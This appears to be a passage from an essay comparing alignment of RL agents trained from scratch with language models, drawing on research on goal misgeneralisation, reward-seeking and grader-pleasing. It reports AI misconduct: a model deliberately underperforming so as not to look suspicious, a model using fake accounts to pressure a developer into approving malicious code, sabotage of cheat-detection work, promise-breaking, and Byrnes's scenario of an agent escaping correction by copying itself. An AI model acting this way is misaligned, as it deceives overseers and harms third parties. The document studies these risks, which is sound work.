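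The researchers then gave the agent a companion that always went the wrong way. The agent followed it, losing reward at each sphere, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had evidence of these losses, but it kept following because following had always earned reward before.

An incompetent agent would have been safer than the one that followed the wrong guide. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and lost very little reward. The agent that followed the wrong guide lost a great deal because it was still good at getting past obstacles. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if a planning agent has learned a biased picture of reward, understanding the world better will help it plan more competently for the wrong thing. An agent's abilities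 and its goals therefore need to be tested separately.

### What varied training leaves open

For the coin, a surprisingly small change to training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more randomness helped further. In those levels, the agent missed out on 10 points if it ran past the coin, so the two goals no longer earned the same reward. Shah and colleagues found that the same remedy prevented the failure. For the agent that followed its companion, the equivalent would be training it with a mixture of good and bad guides.

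This is weaker support for the breadth claim than it looks, because CoinRun's generated levels were already varied. That variety made the agent competent on new levels, but the coin stayed in the same place. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a condition for goal misgeneralisation, since an agent that has only memorised a few levels will simply fail on a new one. Variety corrects the goal only if it includes cases where the right and wrong goals require different actions.

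A little variety may not be enough, either. In a maze game, the researchers trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then enlarged the area where the cheese might be. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large, although location had stopped being a reliable guide much earlier.

Sometimes the designers have not decided what they want. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, but they had not needed to specify which during training.

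XLand avoided part of this problem by giving its agents the goal of each game and changing that goal constantly. An agent that must hold a purple sphere in one game and avoid being seen in the next cannot succeed with a single habit such as running right. But the agents could receive only goals that the designers' code could express, and the designers had left out most of what people care about.

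Designers also cannot vary, during training, everything that might matter. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurant tables for a woman called Alice and her friends. It might have learned to arrange what Alice prefers or to arrange meals in restaurants, and before 2020 there was little reason to suspect that these goals differed. Training data have countless fixed features like this, such as the absence of a major world war. An agent could instead keep track of several goals that fit its training and ask a person whenever those goals would lead to different actions. The CoinRun agent would then have asked its designers what to do as soon as the coin moved, but in a complicated world an agent might have to ask about nearly everything.

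### A reward that adapts to the user

Silver and Sutton try to avoid fixing the reward in advance. They accept that an agent pursuing a single measurement would not reliably do what its user wanted, so they propose a neural network that combines measurements into a reward and keeps learning.

Suppose someone asks for help getting fit. In the simplest version, the network might calculate

r = w₁ × steps + w₂ × sleep − w₃ × resting heart rate

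The agent learns which advice raises r, while a slower process adjusts the weights to raise the satisfaction that the user reports. If the user complains of sore knees, w₁ might fall, and the network could start to factor in pain. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measurements optimised at the lower level. A few complaints could then guide a lot of practice that nobody has to supervise.

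The design deals with a weakness of the boat's reward, which stayed the same however badly the boat behaved. It would also let different users have different goals. Silver and Sutton present it as a sketch of one approach that might work. In an interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver describes a system that makes too many paperclips, notices that people are becoming distressed, and changes what it optimises. He adds that he does not claim to have the answers, and that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research.

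### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes, who works on alignment for this kind of agent, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning. But he thinks their plan would produce an agent that cooperates only as long as it benefits from doing so.

He first argues that an agent could manipulate the measurements. If a wearable tracker counts steps, the agent could strap it to a paint shaker. If exam results measure someone's Spanish, it could bribe the examiner. User feedback doesn't prevent this, because a capable agent could also pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. Changing how the measurements are weighted doesn't help if every available combination would reward something harmful when an agent pursues it hard enough.

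Byrnes next describes a problem that can arise even when the reward is well chosen. An agent that plans must choose a plan before receiving its reward, so it relies on a learned estimate of the plan's value, which the critic provides in an actor-critic agent. Training keeps this estimate close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two can diverge in new ones, as they did when the coin moved. An inventive agent will keep thinking of plans that lead to new situations.

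In his clearest example, someone who has never taken an addictive drug may refuse it, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly. They act on their learned estimate rather than the reward. People with addictions sometimes go further and take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward. We admire this in people, but it should worry anyone who hopes to control an agent by designing its reward.

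Designers now correct a misbehaving agent by switching it off, changing the reward or the world, and training it again. This works only if the mistake is reversible. It would work for the boat, and Byrnes expects it to keep working for some time.

Shah and colleagues built a miniature world in which an agent earned reward by chopping down trees. The trees grew back faster when more were standing, and the agent learned continuously without anyone resetting the world. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down the whole forest, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where an empty forest could not regrow, the agent could not recover after cutting down every tree.

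The forest agent destroyed its source of reward by accident. Byrnes is more concerned about an agent that foresees correction and plans around it. If its goal differs from the designers' goal, being switched off would keep it from reaching that goal, so it might behave well until it had copied itself elsewhere or gained control of its own reward. That plan might well earn a terrible reward, but by then the designers could no longer use it to correct the agent.

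Byrnes doesn't expect an agent that learned only from reward to hold back out of decency. Most people care about others and want to fit in, which he attributes to innate drives. Someone without those drives who watches a man queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but gains no reason to respect the queue. Language models pick up human habits from human text, but such an agent would have neither the innate drives nor the text to learn from.

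This also matters for Goertzel's preschool. A pupil without social drives could learn exactly which behaviour its teachers called kind and produce it without caring about their welfare at all. More lessons might only make its imitation more convincing. Byrnes thinks a reward that produces real compassion probably exists, since something in the human brain produces it, but he says nobody yet knows how to specify such a reward.

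Silver and Sutton's published plan allows some use of human data, which might supply some of those habits. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, seems to leave less room for it. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the company's investor Sequoia Capital, Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns without pretraining or human data, in a world built to teach it. If the company does this, the last part of Byrnes's objection applies fully.

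### How far the objection goes

The best reply is that agents will become expert planners gradually. A weak agent will try clumsy tricks, people will catch them, and the corrections will shape its values long before it could resist. It might learn to accept correction as thoroughly as it learns anything else. Developers also have a strong reason to make this work, because customers have little use for an agent that cheats. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that developers may have to solve much of the specification gaming problem just to get very capable agents.

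Byrnes partly agrees, replying that if a model can learn to get mathematics problems right, it can also learn that flagrant lying and cheating are bad. The disagreement is about what happens later. While an agent is weak, "accept correction" and "accept correction when you can't avoid it" lead to the same behaviour, just as seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level did. The obvious remedy is to train the agent on cases where the two lead to different behaviour, but outside a simulator that means giving a capable agent a real chance to escape.

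Designers could limit the damage by rewarding only short-term results, such as a user's fitness over the next hour. The agent would then have little reason to seize control, but it would also lose the ability to pursue goals over months or years, one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

In a talk, Sutton asked why people already feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that Sutton is happy to reason about how future agents will learn, so he can reason about their motives too. That is a fair answer, but Byrnes is all but certain that an agent of this kind would only pretend to be kind, and the experiments don't justify so much confidence. Their agents ran to the wrong place or followed the wrong guide, and none was hiding anything. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were designed to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples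 reveal little about how often it would occur otherwise. Byrnes has shown that the plan gives no good reason to expect a safe agent, which is enough to make following it reckless, but not that the agent must turn out hostile.

### What designers can learn in a simulator

Simulators are well suited to studying these failures. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin, change nothing else, and rerun the agent as often as they liked. They knew the true reward, so they could tell for certain whether the agent had achieved it. They could also make the coin invisible to measure how often an agent touched it by accident. Nobody got hurt when an agent failed. A company that tested Alice's assistant on real people would have had none of these advantages.

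A simulator also lets designers test, with almost no risk, whether an agent tries to escape their control. They can build a world with an off switch, give the agent an apparent chance to disable it, and see whether it does.

If the agent leaves the switch alone, its designers have learned less. Suppose it behaves well in 10,000 independent tests. Standard statistics give 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000, which could still mean about 300 failures in a million uses. Even that bound holds only if the tests resemble the situations the agent will meet outside the virtual world. Goal misgeneralisation tends to appear when something changes that the designers had taken for granted.

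The known reward also disappears outside the virtual world. An agent that has maximised points in a game as intended might receive a new reward when it leaves, based on heart rates, exam results and complaints. Its good record in the game is evidence only of how it behaves under the old reward.

A sufficiently capable agent might also recognise when it is being tested. Shah and colleagues compare two imaginary systems. One does what its designers intend. The other has a different goal but knows that bad behaviour would get it shut down. Both behave perfectly in training, and repeating the test would not separate them unless the second system mistook the simulator for the real world. A more realistic simulator might fool it, but a capable agent would have more ways to spot the difference. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest examining a model's internal computation as well as its behaviour.

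Finally, Silver and Sutton want agents that never stop learning. An agent that passes a test in January will have different weights by June, and Shah and colleagues' forest agent did its damage because it had improved. Designers could keep testing copies in a simulator while the original was at work, but to catch a fault in time, they would have to simulate each new situation before the original met it.

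## Alignment when behaviour starts from human text

An agent trained purely on reward learns about promises, queues and other people's feelings only if they affect its score, whereas a language model learns about them from human text before anyone trains it for a task. Jan Leike, who became head of alignment at OpenAI in 2021, argued that this made language models a better starting point for alignment than the game-playing agents they had overtaken.

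### Leike's argument

Leike made the case in a blog post in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. In the opening, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, he recalls that a few years earlier AGI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in many games. Such agents would have pursued simple objectives, such as winning or surviving, and known little about human values. Aligning them would have taken a lot of effort, starting with creating a goal that matched what people want.

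In a 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Leike said that an agent might have become very smart by solving the games in OpenAI's Universe without understanding language, morality or what people care about. A language model can explain what a given moral philosophy would recommend, and people can tell it in words what they want. Fairly little extra data is also enough to change how it behaves. Leike was especially impressed by InstructGPT, which people had preferred to a far larger model that lacked the same training. InstructGPT also followed instructions in German, though its training examples were almost all in English.

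The argument needs three premises:

- A model trained on human text knows what people value.
- It acts on that knowledge.
- Further training preserves this.

Leike considered much of this unsolved. He told 80,000 Hours that training on human preferences would stop working once models did things that people could not evaluate. If people penalise a model for every bug they find in its code, it might learn to avoid all bugs, or only the ones people would find. His plan was therefore to align a system just capable enough to do useful alignment research, and have it help align the next one. That is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, but the researchers would have to be able to trust their assistant, which could persuade them to use methods that don't work.

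### Knowing what people value

The premise about knowledge has held up best, and some of the evidence for it comes from misconduct. Anthropic has described a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model could predict how a person would judge its behaviour and plan around that. OpenAI's boat-racing agent had no information about what people would object to, so it went in circles without hiding it.

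Even when developers know what people value, they have to choose which values a model should follow, because people disagree. In 2023 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a list of principles that drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the company's own research. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* stresses that such a constitution is an input to training, not a description of the finished model. A program samples principles from it while generating training data, and the developers then have to check how the model behaves.

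### Acting on that knowledge

OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to directly reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. It trained models on realistic situations it had built in fields such as health, science and education, then tested them on more than 50 separate benchmarks. They did better on over 80% of the benchmarks than models given the same amount of computing power but not this training.

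In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with their own data because OpenAI had not released the original data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a model with downloadable weights, for 100 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 attempts per prompt. The model improved in fields missing from its training and became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a hostile character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspected that their data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

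This supports Leike. About 51,000 attempts is very few by the standards of game-playing agents, and the good behaviour carried over to situations the model had not practised. CoinRun's agents, by contrast, did not go for the coin once it had moved. But better average scores don't show that a model will behave well when misconduct would help it finish a difficult task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into that problem in 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's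 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Four earlier incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, are weaker evidence of bad values because the models had been falsely told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. Most of those transcripts would have given a model no chance to do such harm, so the search doesn't show how often models misbehave when they have the chance. AISI's figure of nine in 43 doesn't apply to ordinary use either, because the task was hacking and the safeguards were off. Models act on what they know often enough to be useful, but not reliably enough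 to be trusted with anything dangerous.

### When a model learns to cheat

Long reinforcement learning could wear away good behaviour that a model had at the start. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied one way this might happen. They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tests, for example by making a program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training where these tricks worked.

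The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Training on human preferences then made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, although it still cheated almost every time. This is probably because a model learns from text what sort of character cheats, so training it to cheat against the rules also strengthens that character. Permission removes this link because cheating that is allowed implies nothing about the model's character.

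The agent that drove a boat in circles for points learned only to circle, because it had no concept of cheating that could spread to other behaviour. A language model's knowledge of people can therefore make a flawed reward more harmful, though it also let the researchers limit the harm with a one-sentence instruction. Anthropic had given the model knowledge of the tricks and chosen tasks where they worked, so the experiment shows what can follow from cheating but doesn't measure how often ordinary training leads to it.

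### Siding with the grader

A model can also learn to seek approval from its grader, the program or model that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, this model behaves just like one that learned to do what they intended. This is another case of goal misgeneralisation, in which the unintended goal is the grader's approval rather than the right-hand end of the level.

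Langosco and colleagues separated two goals by moving the coin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research did so by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another; in the other's, these preferences were swapped. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them.

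Some of the preferences were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, because neither choice is right or wrong. If each copy adopts whatever style it believes the grader likes, the grader must be influencing it. Other pairs set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law.

The researchers first checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions tended to side more with the grader. Their choices between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little.

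In the most worrying test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it had to break that promise to complete its task. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Percentages can hide differences near 0 or 100, so for the programming styles Højmark and colleagues used log-odds instead:

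gap = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the two beliefs. On this scale the gap in the promise test rises from about 0.7 to about 4.2.

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it honest. Its honesty depended on what it expected to be rewarded, even when its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict.

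In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 percentage points to 86. This fits Anthropic's finding that cheating can change more than the behaviour that earned the reward.

The versions of o3 in the experiment had no safety training, so these results don't measure the o3 that people used. The tests also covered only programming, where reward pressure is strong and signs of a grader are common. The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking.

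### Why variety may make this worse

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already sometimes shows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to express this:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

The left-hand side is how much one batch of training changes the strength of a behaviour. On the right, π is the proportion of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is the average advantage of those answers, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. If two behaviours earn the same advantage, the batch changes one that appears in 30% of answers thirty times as much as one that appears in 1%, and it doesn't change a behaviour that never appears.

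Beam's developers found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its behaviour afterwards, but the frequency of a behaviour could change dramatically. They set the constant from a single run, and a version of the equation then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. So Leike was right that the starting point matters. What a model has learned from text determines π, and the reward determines whether the behaviour then becomes more common or disappears.

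Training can make a behaviour more common even if the behaviour has no effect on the reward. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to repair a program, and four pass the tests. If three of the four successes end with a boastful summary, but only three of the 12 failures do, training will make boasting more common, even though the tests don't check for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrated this in a simple simulated learner by keeping the reward the same while varying how strongly an irrelevant trait was correlated with good actions. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

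Varied training may give reward-seeking an advantage. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

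Suppose a training run contains 1,000 successful attempts, spread evenly across the kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one of them can be reinforced about 100 times. With 1,000 kinds, it can be reinforced about once. But the habit of asking "what will the grader check?" can help with every task, so it may be reinforced 1,000 times in both cases. *Physics of RL* found the same pattern in a toy model. Enough extra variety let reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it was rarer at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplied the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

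This complicates the breadth claim. XLand's designers wanted varied tasks because variety rewards general strategies over narrow ones, but seeking reward is itself a general strategy. Moving the coin during training also fixed the CoinRun agent's goal, but only because an agent with the wrong goal then lost reward. A model that correctly guesses what its grader will reward loses nothing when the tasks change, so adding more tasks may not reveal that it is seeking reward.

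But trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, so variety should favour it for the same reason. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader is wrong, and there the reward-seeker does better. Accurate graders therefore matter more than the number of tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also says it is far from certain that motives of this kind will arise. It suggests that methods such as Anthropic's, which gave the model permission to cheat, could let good motives earn nearly as much reward.

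### Roles, deceit and good manners

Human text contains swindlers as well as honest people, so a model that learns from it can play either. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats a model's motivations as internal features the model uses to simulate characters. On this view, rewarding an answer also strengthens the character behind it. That would explain why permission to cheat made such a difference in Anthropic's experiment. It also fits a puzzle Leike and his interviewer discussed in 2023: a model that refuses to help with a crime may agree if the request is part of a play.

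XLand's agents could hide behind a ramp, but they couldn't have invented a false identity or guessed which message would wear a developer down, both of which Mythos 5 could try. People write a great deal about persuasion, fraud and how others get caught, and a model can't learn what people value from their writing without learning much of this too.

Polite behaviour is also poor evidence of good motives. Leike, like Shah and colleagues, worried about a system that behaves well only while people are watching. A language model can also explain its good intentions fluently, whether or not it has them, and this can win people's trust in a way that an agent running to the right in CoinRun could not.

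A test that reveals when a simpler agent is seeking reward may not work on a language model. In some transcripts that Højmark and colleagues published, a model recognised that the choice between grader and user was a test. It then sided with the user, which looks like loyalty, because it expected graders to reward that choice.

Developers do have some checks that they lacked with game agents. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other models can read it. Reading it has exposed cheating that the final answer would have hidden. But a model can act on a belief it hasn't written down, and if training rewards reasoning that looks good, the reasoning may become less honest. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's safety practices, thezvi complains that the company exposed its models' reasoning to this pressure "quite a lot".

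Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of this activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These findings are better evidence than a model's own account of itself, although a model can be aware of a grader without wanting to please it.

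### How experts read the evidence

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, has become more optimistic. In January 2026 he published a post called *Alignment Is Not Solved But Increasingly Looks Solvable*. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary, quoted on the wiki page *Jan Leike*, Leike thinks that developers are aligning existing models pretty well, and that if they can become really confident in those models, they could have thousands of them work on aligning more capable ones. Alexander agreed that this was the best hope but had reservations about its assumptions.

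Anthropic's own assessment moved slightly the other way during 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, says Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

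METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the document in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

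Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. Even so, their reasoning matters more for Leike's argument than their verdict. Greater ability would be less of a worry if models were safe because they had learned and kept human values, but if they are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough harm, that protection will weaken as they improve. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from AI-run research was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

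A similar dispute concerns the hacking tests. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and both saw newer models behave better, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why. The improvement would support Leike's optimism if it came from better training, but would leave the question open if the models simply recognised the test. Repeating the test can't settle which explanation is right if the models recognise it each time.

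### The two paths compared

The table compares agents trained from scratch in virtual worlds with language models that receive further training by reward.

| | Agents trained from scratch | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of goals | Whatever earned reward in training | Characters and habits from text, then human preferences, written principles and graders |
| Knowledge of human values | Only what affected the score | Extensive, including how to deceive people |
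| Ease of instruction | A special code for goals, or a new reward | Ordinary language |
| Effect of long reinforcement learning | Creates abilities and goals together | Can strengthen good habits or make them depend on the grader |

Language models clearly know more than XLand's agents did and are easier to instruct. Developers can write down a principle, give examples and ask the model what it understood, none of which was possible with those agents. A misunderstanding is also easier to find when the model can talk about it, though it may not tell the truth.

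The comparison of goals is less one-sided. Langosco and colleagues could list the two goals that fitted their agent's training and design a test to separate them, but a language model may have learned more characters than anyone can list. The model's likely goals are closer to human ones, which makes them much better than the agent's goal of running to the right, but people would find it harder to notice a nearly right goal than an absurd one.

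Long reinforcement learning could erase much of the difference between the two paths. Steven Byrnes's objection to learning from reward concerns future agents in which reinforcement learning plays a far more central role than it did in o3. The o3 experiment suggests that some of the same problems can appear sooner, in a model that began with human text. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which behaviour that is already common before reinforcement learning becomes even more dominant during it. This suggests that it may still help to train models to behave well before reinforcement learning begins, not only afterwards.

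A direct test would be to train one of two copies of a pretrained model in good conduct, then put both through the same long reinforcement learning with the same imperfect graders. If the copy trained in good conduct still kept its promises much more often at the end, even when it believed the grader rewarded breaking them, its early training would have lasted. If both copies ended up following the grader, the language model's better start would only have delayed this outcome.
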